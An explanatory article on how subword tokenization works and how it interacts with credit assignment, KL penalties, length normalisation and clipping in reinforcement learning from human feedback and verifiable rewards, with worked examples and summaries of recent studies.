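# How tokenization affects reward assignment and safety behaviour in language models

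## What are tokens, and in what units do people judge text?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Tokens are entries in a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. Many are common words, and others are word fragments, punctuation marks or short runs of digits. A separate program, the tokenizer, converts text into tokens before the model processes it (encoding) and converts the model's tokens back into text (decoding), so chatbot users never see the tokens.

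People judge text in units other than tokens. A rater reads two complete answers and picks the better one, while a fact-checker underlines a false date. Developers train models on judgments like these to make them more helpful and to have them refuse dangerous requests. The training has to turn every judgment into changes in the probabilities of single tokens. Two related questions are how well this conversion works and whether a model that learned to refuse a request still refuses when the same words are split into different tokens.

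### Why models work with word fragments

A vocabulary of whole words would be easier to understand, but it would grow too large, because "love", "loving", "loved" and "lovingly" would each need an entry. *Tokenization algorithms*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a popular open-source model library, explains that any word missing from the vocabulary would be replaced by a single "unknown" marker. A vocabulary of single characters avoids both problems, but it makes sequences much longer, and a letter such as "l" carries far less meaning than "love".

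Subword vocabularies are a compromise between whole words and single characters. They keep common words whole and split rare ones into pieces. For example, one vocabulary might split "annoyingly" into "annoying" + "ly", and another into "annoy" + "ing" + "ly".

The usual way to build such a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a method of compressing files. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists models that use it, including OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, three generations of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The method starts from single characters, counts how often each pair of neighbours occurs in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and then repeats the process.

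Hugging Face's *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* uses an example corpus of five words: "hug" occurs 10 times, "pug" 5, "pun" 12, "bun" 4 and "hugs" 5. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters b, g, h, n, p, s and u.

| Round | Pair merged | Count | The corpus afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | every word split into single letters, so that "hugs" is h u g s |
| 1 | u + g | 20 | h ug, p ug, p u n, b u n, h ug s |
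| 2 | u + n | 16 | h ug, p ug, p un, b un, h ug s |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug, p ug, p un, b un, hug s |

Recounting the pairs after each merge can change which pair is merged next. At the start, p + u occurs 17 times, more often than u + n. But the first merge turns "pug" into p + ug, which removes five occurrences of p + u, so u + n is merged second. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the developer decides when to stop. GPT-2's tokenizer has 50,257 entries: 256 starting symbols, 50,000 symbols created by merges and one marker for the end of a text.

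To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Hugs" goes from h + u + g + s to h + ug + s and then to hug + s. "Bug" never occurred in the corpus, but its letters did, so it becomes b + ug. The tokenizer cannot encode the "m" in "mug" because the toy vocabulary lacks that letter. GPT-2 and many later models avoid this problem by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, instead of from letters. Most of their tokens are still longer than one byte, unlike those of models that read raw bytes without merging.

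This procedure chooses tokens by frequency, without regard to meaning or grammar, and the order of the merges determines how a word splits. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Thing" into "T" + "hing", although its vocabulary also contains "Th" and "ing". *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that some entries in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, such as "Brit" and "redd", mean little until later tokens complete them.

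### Spaces, capitals, digits and different tokenizers

Most tokenizers for English attach a space to the word that follows it, so "red" in the middle of a sentence becomes the token " red". OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* lists " red", " Red" and "Red" as three tokens with different numbers. The model has to learn from its training data that these tokens are related.

Numbers split less predictably. In an example from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a tutorial on the site of the teaching group fast.ai, 127 is one token, while 677 and 804 are two tokens each. The split again depends on how often the digits appear together in the text the developers used to build the tokenizer, not on the numbers' arithmetic properties.

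Each model family has its own tokenizer, and developers change tokenizers between versions. OpenAI alone had three encodings in use at the time of *How to count tokens with tiktoken* (Sanders, 2022). One of them, cl100k_base, splits "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Anthropic changed the tokenizer for Claude Opus 4.7 and warned that the same input can now take up to 1.35 times as many tokens (quoted in Willison, 2026). For ordinary English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* suggests a rule of thumb of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token.

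### Canonical and non-canonical tokenization

A vocabulary can allow several ways to split the same text. With the ten-entry toy vocabulary, "hugs" could be hug + s, h + ug + s or h + u + g + s. The merge rules always produce hug + s, so this is the canonical tokenization of "hugs", meaning the one token sequence that the tokenizer produces for the text. The other two are non-canonical tokenizations, meaning other token sequences that decode to exactly the same text.

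Vieira and colleagues state this with two functions, an encoder $\tau$ from text to tokens and a decoder $\kappa$ from tokens to text. Encoding a text and then decoding it always returns the original, so $\kappa(\tau(\text{text})) = \text{text}$. A token sequence $v$ is canonical exactly when decoding it and then encoding the result returns the same sequence, so that $\tau(\kappa(v)) = v$. With GPT-2's tokenizer, the two tokens "Th" + "inging" are non-canonical because decoding and re-encoding them gives the three tokens "T" + "hing" + "ing", which shows that the canonical form need not be the shortest one.

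A string of $n$ characters can be split into tokens in at most $2^{n-1}$ ways, because each of the $n-1$ gaps between neighbouring characters either is or is not a token boundary. *Joint Optimization for Greedy Longest-match Tokenization* (2026) illustrates this growth with the five letters of "table", which have 16 possible segmentations. Fewer are available in practice, because every piece must be in the vocabulary. "Hugs" has eight conceivable segmentations, but only three remain with a toy vocabulary that lacks pieces such as "gs" and "hu". Longer texts can still have an enormous number. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculated that Llama 2's vocabulary allows more than $10^{267}$ tokenizations of the abstract of their paper, *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*

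Under standard BPE training a model only ever meets canonical sequences. (Some developers deliberately skip merges at random during training, a technique known as BPE dropout, so that the model sees several splits of the same word.) Yet the usual model architecture gives every token in the vocabulary some probability at every step, however small. It follows that every non-canonical sequence also has some probability, and that the probability of a piece of text is a sum over all the token sequences that decode to it:

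$$p(\text{text}) = \sum_{v:\ \kappa(v)=\text{text}} p(v), \qquad p(v) = \prod_{t} p(v_t \mid v_1, \dots, v_{t-1})$$

Under the toy vocabulary, the sum for "hugs" has three terms. For a paragraph, nobody can compute the sum directly. Geh and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-hard, which makes it at least as difficult as NP-hard problems, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. In practice, researchers and developers compute only the canonical term and treat it as the whole sum.

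That shortcut is usually accurate. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) estimated the full sum by random sampling and found that ignoring the other tokenizations changed a text's log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases. The gap was larger for text with long, complex words. Geh and colleagues found that Llama 2, Gemma and Mamba also concentrate probability on the canonical tokenization, except for some rare words. For the invented word "Hypnopaturist", Gemma gave 99.48% of the word's total probability to the non-canonical split "Hyp" + "no" + "patu" + "rist" and only 0.04% to the canonical split "Hyp" + "nop" + "atu" + "rist".

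Model-generated text is somewhat different because errors accumulate. Suppose each new token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of departing from the canonical tokenization. Then about one in ten 1,000-token responses will contain a non-canonical stretch, even though the canonical choice was nearly certain at every point. Geh and colleagues found that longer sampled sequences were less often canonical, with most of the departures in code and in languages other than English.

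Vieira and colleagues show that if a share $Z$ of a model's outputs is canonical, restricting the model to canonical sequences brings it closer to the true distribution of text by exactly $-\log_2 Z$ bits. At $Z = 0.9$ that is only about 0.15 bits per text, so the canonical form is normally enough for measuring how probable a text is. But we can't infer from the size of these probabilities whether a model also behaves the same way on a non-canonical input.

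### How human judgments become training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a model on people's preferences. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on human-written example answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, they use the reward model's scores to adjust the first model.

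The data for the reward model are comparisons. For a prompt $x$, a person sees two responses and chooses one; call the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. The reward model $r$ gives each response a single number, and the Bradley-Terry model, a classical formula for paired comparisons, turns the difference between the two numbers into a probability that the person prefers $y_w$:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

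Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over all comparisons. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the winner's score is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so they have no natural zero, and developers usually rescale them before the next stage.

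The person's label records which response they preferred as a whole, but not which sentence, word or token made the difference. The reward model takes tokens as input, like any other language model. Developers typically build it from the fine-tuned model by replacing the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single score.

In the last stage, the model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks an action in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The policy $\pi$ generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm raises or lowers the probability of each token in it.

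The direction and size of each change depend on the token's advantage, which is how much better the result was than the policy's average from the same point. Suppose responses continuing from some point score 0.6 on average, and those that continue with a particular token average 0.2. That token's advantage is −0.4, so training makes it less likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the most common algorithm in this line of work, also limits how far a single update can move any token's probability.

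A policy that simply chases the reward model's score will sooner or later find text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood after the first stage. The full quantity that training tries to maximise, on average over prompts and sampled responses, is

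$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Since the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the logarithm is a sum with one term per token:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

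Two features of this set-up come from tokenization. First, $y$ in the penalty stands for the particular token sequence that the policy sampled, so $\pi(y \mid x)$ is only one term in the sum over tokenizations that gives the probability of the text a reader sees. Second, the penalty and the advantages have a value at every token, while the reward model gives one score after the last token. Chai and colleagues note that splitting words into fragments makes this mismatch worse. At three-quarters of a word per token, a 300-word answer is roughly 400 separate choices that share one score, and spreading the score over them is the problem of credit assignment.

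### One answer in four units

Some human judgments are much finer than a choice between two answers. In Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 research competition, people marked the passages of model-written answers that lacked factual support, in 14 languages. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes two kinds of label made from these marks. Soft labels cover any span that at least one annotator marked, and hard labels cover spans that more than half of them marked. A related competition in 2026 asks for a decision on every character of an answer about a picture. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) gives the example of a picture of three apples and the answer "There are five apples and a banana", where the marked spans may be "five" and "a banana".

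Annotators chose where these spans start and end. The Mu-SHROOM data also include the tokens that the answering model produced, as *Span-Level Hallucination Detection for LLM-Generated Answers* (2025) describes, and the span boundaries do not always match the token boundaries. Some marked spans are shorter than a single token.

One question in Mu-SHROOM is when the Swedish Navy was founded. The model's output was "The Swedish navy was founded in 1625." The usual date is 1522. All the annotators marked "1625", about 18% also marked "was founded in", and 9% marked the opening words as well. The table shows the output in four units, with tokens from two real tokenizers; ␣ marks a space inside a token.

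| Unit | The answer in that unit |
|---|---|
| Whole answer, as a rater compares it | The Swedish navy was founded in 1625. |
| Span that most annotators marked | 1625 |
| Words | The / Swedish / navy / was / founded / in / 1625 |
| Tokens, GPT-2 | The / ␣Swedish / ␣navy / ␣was / ␣founded / ␣in / ␣16 / 25 / . |
| Tokens, cl100k_base | The / ␣Swedish / ␣navy / ␣was / ␣founded / ␣in / ␣ / 162 / 5 / . |

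Words and tokens match for most of the sentence, apart from the spaces, but they differ at the year, which is the only part of the answer that is wrong. Under GPT-2's tokenizer, the marked span begins in the middle of a token, because "␣16" includes the space before the number. A system that can only mark whole tokens therefore has to mark five characters where the annotators marked four. Mu-SHROOM scores hard labels by dividing the number of characters both sides marked by the number either side marked, so this system would get 0.8 for a marking that no human reader would call imperfect. Under cl100k_base, the span exactly covers two tokens, "162" and "5", but neither is a meaningful part of a date.

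A rater who compares "The Swedish navy was founded in 1625." with "The Swedish navy was founded in 1522." will prefer the second, and the reward model receives that one preference. The first six tokens are the same in both answers and contain no error. The date can no longer be correct after "␣16" under one tokenizer or "162" under the other, and the "25" or "5" that follows only completes it.

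## Which tokens get the credit when a whole response earns one reward?

Suppose a reward model scores "The Swedish navy was founded in 1625." below the policy's average. Under GPT-2's tokenizer the answer has nine tokens, and only the two that make up the year are wrong, but the simplest training methods give all nine the same negative advantage. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the reward model and checks, for instance, whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that nearly all RLVR methods also apply one advantage to the whole completion.

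In the plainest version of the method, giving every token the full advantage doesn't favour words with more tokens, even though a three-token word appears to get the advantage three times. The exceptions all come from changing one of the steps behind this result.

### Why extra pieces do not add credit

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, moves the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

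$$g = A \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $A$ is the advantage of the whole response, $T$ is its number of tokens, and each gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction that raises one token's log-probability fastest. By the chain rule of probability, the token log-probabilities add up to that of the whole response. Because $A$ is the same for every token, it can stand outside the sum:

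$$g = A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The number of tokens has dropped out. What remains is one advantage and one log-probability.

The same holds for a single word. Suppose the policy gives a word probability 0.2. As one token, the word contributes $\log 0.2 = -1.61$ to the sum. As three tokens with probabilities 0.25, 0.8 and 1, it contributes $-1.39 - 0.22 + 0 = -1.61$. Each token gets the full advantage, but splitting the word does not change its total log-probability. The third token already has probability 1, so training cannot raise that probability further.

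This argument holds only if every token has the same advantage, with no discount for distance from the reward. The terms for each token must also be summed without dividing by the number of tokens or limiting each term separately. Popular algorithms break one or more of these conditions.

### Do words with more pieces pay a larger KL penalty?

Splitting a word into more tokens may affect its KL penalty, since developers usually compute the penalty token by token, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, warns that rare words therefore incur a larger total penalty, because tokenizers split them into more subwords.

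Splitting a word into more tokens does not change its total log-ratio penalty, provided the policy and the reference model each still give the whole word the same probability. This follows from the chain rule. Suppose the policy gives a word probability 0.3 and the reference model gives it 0.2. As a single token, its log-ratio is $\log(0.3/0.2) = 0.405$. Now split the word into three tokens, to which the policy gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8 and the reference model gives 0.4, 0.625 and 0.8. The products are still 0.3 and 0.2, and the three log-ratios, 0.223, 0.182 and 0, add up to the same 0.405.

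The exact KL divergence, which averages over all the completions the policy could generate, behaves the same way. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) states that the divergence over whole completions equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Tokens to which both the policy and the reference model assign probability 1 add nothing to this sum.

In a real training run, rare words might still receive larger penalties than common ones. This could be because training changed their probabilities more. Rare words also have more tokens, so the number of tokens would then correlate with the larger penalty without causing it.

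*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) makes an argument similar enough to Roitman's to be confused with it. It divides a reasoning trace into stretches of 100 to 500 tokens and single-token decisions about whether to stop or revise, and shows that the penalty on a stretch is a sum of hundreds of terms, while the penalty on a decision has one. But those stretches also contain more text, and so more choices on which the two models can differ, whereas splitting the same text into smaller tokens adds only terms.

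Some implementations, however, replace the log-ratio with another estimate, $\rho - 1 - \log \rho$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. This estimate is right on average, but within one sample the values for a word's pieces need not sum to the value for the whole word. In the example above, the word's penalty is 0.072 as one token and 0.039 as three, so splitting the word lowers its penalty here.

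Second, the penalty compares token sequences, while readers see text. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) considers several outputs that decode to the same action and separates the divergence into two parts. Applied to tokenization, the parts are

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{tokens}} = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{text}} + \text{average KL between the two models' ways of splitting a given text}$$

The last term is never negative, so it penalizes a policy that drifts towards unusual splits even when its text stays the same. The penalty applies only to differences from the reference model's splitting habits, so a policy that splits text into many pieces isn't penalized if the reference model does the same. Models put most of their probability on the canonical tokenization, so this term should usually be small.

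### One text in 20 tokens or 27

Algorithms used in practice are more complicated than REINFORCE, and the token count enters into their calculations. Suppose tokenizer A encodes a response in 20 tokens and tokenizer B encodes it in 27, and the models using them give the text the same probability. Tokenizer B then uses 1.35 times as many tokens, which is the upper end of the increase Anthropic announced for Claude Opus 4.7.

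| Quantity | 20 tokens | 27 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the text's log-probability, plain sum | 1 | 1 |
| KL penalty as a sum of log-ratios | same | same |
| Weight with which the final residual reaches the first token, decay 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Weight on the text's log-probability, GRPO | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| Weight on the text's log-probability, Dr. GRPO | same | same |
| GSPO ratio when the text's total log-ratio is 0.3 | 1.0151 | 1.0112 |

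The third row comes from generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO normally uses to give each token its own advantage. A second network, the value model $V$, predicts the final score from the text so far. The residual at each token is the change in that prediction, plus any reward that arrives there:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

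where $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before position $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount and $\lambda$ a further decay. If both are 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is simply the final score minus $V(s_t)$, whatever the number of tokens in between. With a decay of 0.95, every extra token costs 5%. An end-of-text token follows the response and brings the reward, so the last residual lies 20 or 27 steps after the first token. It arrives there with weight $0.95^{20} = 0.36$ or $0.95^{27} = 0.25$.

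Roitman also warns about dilution in GAE, and the arithmetic is correct, but how much it matters depends on the value model. A good value model lowers its prediction as soon as the policy writes "␣16", so the negative TD error occurs next to the mistake and has to pass back through only a few tokens. With a poor value model, the negative TD error appears only when the reward arrives, and the early tokens then receive less of it under tokenizer B.

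### When a discount counts tokens instead of actions

The problem gets worse for agents, which are models that take a series of actions in an environment and receive rewards along the way. Developers have a good reason to discount later rewards for agents, because an agent should finish a task in few steps. But the model has to generate several tokens for a single step such as "walk to the living room".

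Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* that an agent learns to prefer actions with fewer tokens if the discount applies to every token. With a discount factor of 0.95, an action that earns a reward of 1 is worth $0.95^4 = 0.81$ at its first token if it has five tokens, and $0.95^9 = 0.63$ if it has ten. Discounting every token also treats later words in a phrase as more important than earlier ones, which Wen and colleagues call unrealistic.

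Wen and colleagues' fix, Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition (POAD), discounts future rewards between actions but not between the tokens within an action. They proved that the best policy with this discounting is the same as if each action were a single choice. Every token still gets its own value estimate, so the method can identify "kitchen" as the word that mattered in "walk to kitchen".

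With Llama 2 7B in a cooking game and a household simulator, where each action had 5 to 10 tokens, POAD did at least as well as the best method that treats each action as a whole. It also learned faster than that method and beat the version that applies a discount at every token. It beat that version by more in a data-science task where CodeLlama 7B wrote actions of up to 128 tokens. At 128 tokens, a discount factor of 0.95 per token leaves the first token with 0.15% of the reward.

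Actions with more tokens were also longer and harder here, so comparing tasks does not isolate the effect of token count. An ablation gives better evidence because it keeps the task and tokenizer fixed. As Wen and colleagues lowered the discount factor between tokens from 0.95 to 0.5, performance fell further behind POAD. Both POAD and the whole-action method did much worse without a discount between actions, so removing the discount everywhere was not a solution. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (Wen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) applies the same rule to training with a KL penalty. Each token receives its own share of the penalty, and no discount applies until the action is complete.

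### Dividing by the length of the response

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without a value model. The policy answers each question several times, and the advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. All tokens of the response share that advantage. But GRPO then averages over the tokens where REINFORCE adds them up. Leaving clipping aside, its update for a group of $G$ responses is

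$$g = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{\hat A_i}{|y_i|} \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens. The text in the table gets a weight of 1/20 under tokenizer A and 1/27 under tokenizer B, which is 26% less for the same words and the same reward. (Counting the end-of-text token makes it 25%.)

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that this division reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones, which favours brevity. The division also penalises long wrong answers less than short ones, which favours longer responses when the policy is going to fail. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias causes some of the growth in response length during such training, which others had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. They also examined several popular open-source implementations of PPO and found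 that all of them divide by response length, although PPO's published objective does not.

Their argument concerns longer texts, but the formula counts tokens, so splitting the same text into more tokens has the same effect as lengthening it. If a batch contains two answers with the same content, one in English and one in a language that the tokenizer splits into more pieces, the second answer gets the smaller update. If all the updates in the batch shrank by the same factor, it would matter much less, because AdamW, the usual optimiser, largely cancels that factor.

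The size of the length effect in practice is less clear. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone, as expected from the bias. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is fairly minor in GRPO because the contributions of good and bad responses roughly balance within a step.

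Two well-known variants change the divisor. DAPO sums the loss over all tokens in a group of responses and divides by the total number of tokens, so every token in the group has the same weight. If eight responses have 20 tokens each and one of them is re-encoded in 27, the divisor rises from 160 to 167. The weight of every token then falls by the same 4%, including those in the re-encoded response.

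Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by response length. This restores the plain sum and therefore the chain-rule result. In their experiments, it stopped wrong answers from growing longer and longer and maintained reasoning performance. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, which is unrelated to tokens. With eight attempts at a question, that division multiplies the advantages by 3.0 if one attempt succeeds and by 2.0 if four do. It therefore shifts weight towards very hard and very easy questions and away from evenly split ones, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as "where the real information is".

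### Clipping one piece at a time

PPO, GRPO and DAPO all limit how far an update can move a token. They compute the ratio $\rho_t$ of the token's new probability to its old one, and maximise

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, raising a token's ratio above 1.2 does not increase the objective further, so the token's gradient is zero past that point.

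Clipping each token's probability ratio lets a word's probability change faster when the word has more tokens. Suppose a word's log-probability has risen by 0.3. If the word is one token, its ratio is $e^{0.3} = 1.35$, which is above the upper limit of 1.2, so clipping stops the update. If the word is three tokens whose log-probabilities each rose by 0.1, each ratio is $e^{0.1} = 1.105$, and all three can keep rising until they reach 1.2. The whole word is then $1.2^3 = 1.73$ times as likely as before, or $1.28^3 = 2.10$ times under DAPO's looser limit of 1.28.

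An equal split of the increase over three pieces is the extreme case. If the first piece's log-probability rose by 0.28 and the others' by 0.01 each, the first piece would have a ratio of 1.32, and PPO would clip it almost as it would clip the whole word. A piece that already had probability 0.95 can't rise by more than a factor of about 1.05. The strength of the effect therefore depends on how a word's uncertainty is spread over its pieces, which can be partly determined from the measurements further below.

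Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) clips whole responses, but the clipping still depends on tokenization. GSPO raises the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one to the power $1/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, which gives the geometric mean of the token ratios. If a text's total log-ratio is 0.3, the result is 1.0151 when the text is split into 20 tokens and 1.0112 when it is split into 27, so a limit of 1.013 would clip only the 20-token version. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* reports that GRPO's bias in favour of long wrong answers is more pronounced in GSPO, and that clipping whole responses removes a much larger share of tokens from training. Other methods compute ratios for words or phrases, treating them as macro actions.

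### The same text can still give a different update

So far we have assumed that the two tokenizations have the same probability and respond to training in the same way. The chain rule shows that splitting a word adds no extra weight, but a neural network may still learn different things from the same words when they are split differently.

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, tested this directly. They used one checkpoint of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, that was learning three-digit addition. They computed an update on eight of its responses, then a second update on the same eight after splitting one random token in each response (about one in 25 tokens) into two. The text, rewards and advantages were identical. For scale, they also computed an update on a different batch of eight.

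Splitting one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch did, and splitting a third of the tokens moved it 0.945 times as far. Splitting the earliest possible token in each response had 1.65 times the effect of splitting the latest. The splits mostly changed the update's direction. Updates with and without splits were almost equally long, with an average ratio of 0.983. The similar lengths fit the chain-rule argument, although AdamW tends to equalise step lengths anyway.

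The effect persisted under all five objectives that Dong and Qin compared. On their scale, 0 means identical updates and 1.41 means updates at right angles. The plain sum of log-probabilities scored lowest, at 0.88, and the other four, which include a GRPO-style average and a GSPO-style ratio, scored between 0.95 and 0.97. These runs used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training all the weights lowered the scores to between 0.70 and 0.87.

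Dong and Qin also use a toy model to explain why no reweighting can help in general. The model has four possible strings, *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb*, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The policy writes *ab* and receives a reward.

- If each string is one token, the policy is a single table of four scores. A gradient step raises the score of *ab* and lowers each of the others in proportion to its probability. *Ba* falls twice as much as *bb*, so *ba* is no longer exactly twice as likely as *bb*.
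- If each letter is a token, the policy has one table for the first letter and one for the second letter after each possible first letter. Writing *ab* never touches the table for what follows *b*. *Ba* stays exactly twice as likely as *bb*, whatever weights the algorithm puts on the two tokens.

Both versions started from the same probabilities, and the plain-sum rule favours neither version. They still generalise differently from the same reward, because the tokenization determines which choices share a table. The proof covers only such tables, whereas a real network shares parameters across contexts, so the experiment is better evidence for language models.

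This evidence is about single updates, though, and the comparison with another batch sets a high bar because two batches of eight already gave quite different updates. Dong and Qin also trained to completion on a fixed set of responses to grade-school mathematics problems, splitting a tenth of the tokens in one arm. The unsplit arm finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs. The average difference was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the effect on learning could be large enough to matter or zero.

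### Which tokens training actually changes

Tokens with the same advantage can still change by different amounts. The last layer of a language model gives each vocabulary entry a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. A gradient step on those scores moves the sampled token's logit in proportion to $A(1-p)$, where $A$ is the advantage and $p$ is the token's probability, a relation that *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) uses to analyse such training. For the same advantage, the logit of a token with probability 0.3 moves 70 times as far as that of a token with probability 0.99. *GMTS* (2026) measured the gradients and found that their size rises roughly in line with the token's entropy when both are on logarithmic scales. Entropy here is the policy's uncertainty at that position, which is 0 if one token is certain and increases as the probability is spread more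 evenly.

Entropy is very low at most positions. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. At half of the positions, the entropy was below 0.01, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.9% for the most likely token. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672, roughly the uncertainty of a 60/40 choice. The tokens with the highest average entropy were words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", which set the direction of the next step. Those with the lowest were often word suffixes, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions.

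Wang and colleagues then trained models with DAPO but kept only the gradients of the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 66.6% to 70.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model, from 61.4% to 64.4% for the 14-billion model, and from 53.7% to 54.2% for the 8-billion model. Training only on the other 80% did far worse. If training doesn't need the gradients of four-fifths of the tokens, it probably doesn't need those of many of a word's later pieces.

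Entropy helps identify where learning happens, but selecting tokens by entropy has risks. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) points out that high-entropy tokens tend to have low probability, and that weighting them too heavily can destabilise training. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) warns that selective training can fail because response length collapses or reasoning becomes unstable, even when some of the selected tokens carry a useful signal.

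A second way to find the important tokens is to compare a model before and after training. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse but Critical* with two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one trained with DAPO and one with a more conservative recipe called SimpleRL. They measured how much the next-token probabilities had changed at each position. They found almost no change at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Changes were largest near the start of a response and rose slightly again towards the end.

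Meng and colleagues also showed that these few positions affect accuracy. They generated responses with the original model but inserted the trained model's choice at positions where the two models disagreed. Replacing fewer than 4% of the tokens, under 40 per response, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from about 8% to the trained SimpleRL model's 25%. Inserting the original model's choices into the trained model's responses, at about 5% of the tokens, lowered accuracy back to 8%. Unlike a correlation between entropy and learning, these interventions show cause and effect.

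Meng and colleagues' results do not entirely match the entropy account. DAPO also changed some of the original model's confident predictions, and did so more often with an upper clip limit of 1.28 than with 1.2. Meng and colleagues also could not tell from the token alone whether a prediction would change. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at positions with large changes, yet most occurrences of "the" hardly changed.

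*DelTA* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2026) offers an explanation of how a single shared advantage ends up selecting so few tokens. It describes the update as the sum of the token gradients from good responses minus the sum from bad ones. A token becomes more likely if its gradient points more towards the first sum than the second. Nobody designed this form of credit assignment, and it works badly when both sums come largely from text that good and bad responses share, such as formatting or, in the Swedish Navy example, "The Swedish navy was founded in".

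DelTA gives tokens that are typical of only one side a weight of up to 1.2, and shared tokens a weight as low as 0.8. On seven mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 28.4% with DelTA, compared with 23.0% with plain DAPO and 24.8% with the high-entropy method of Wang and colleagues. This partly replicates their result, since the high-entropy method again beat plain DAPO. Zhang and colleagues also trained on only the half of the tokens with the highest DelTA weights, and this worked better than training on all of them. A random half performed about as well as all the tokens, so the gain came from which tokens they kept rather than from training on fewer. Training on the half with the lowest weights soon collapsed.

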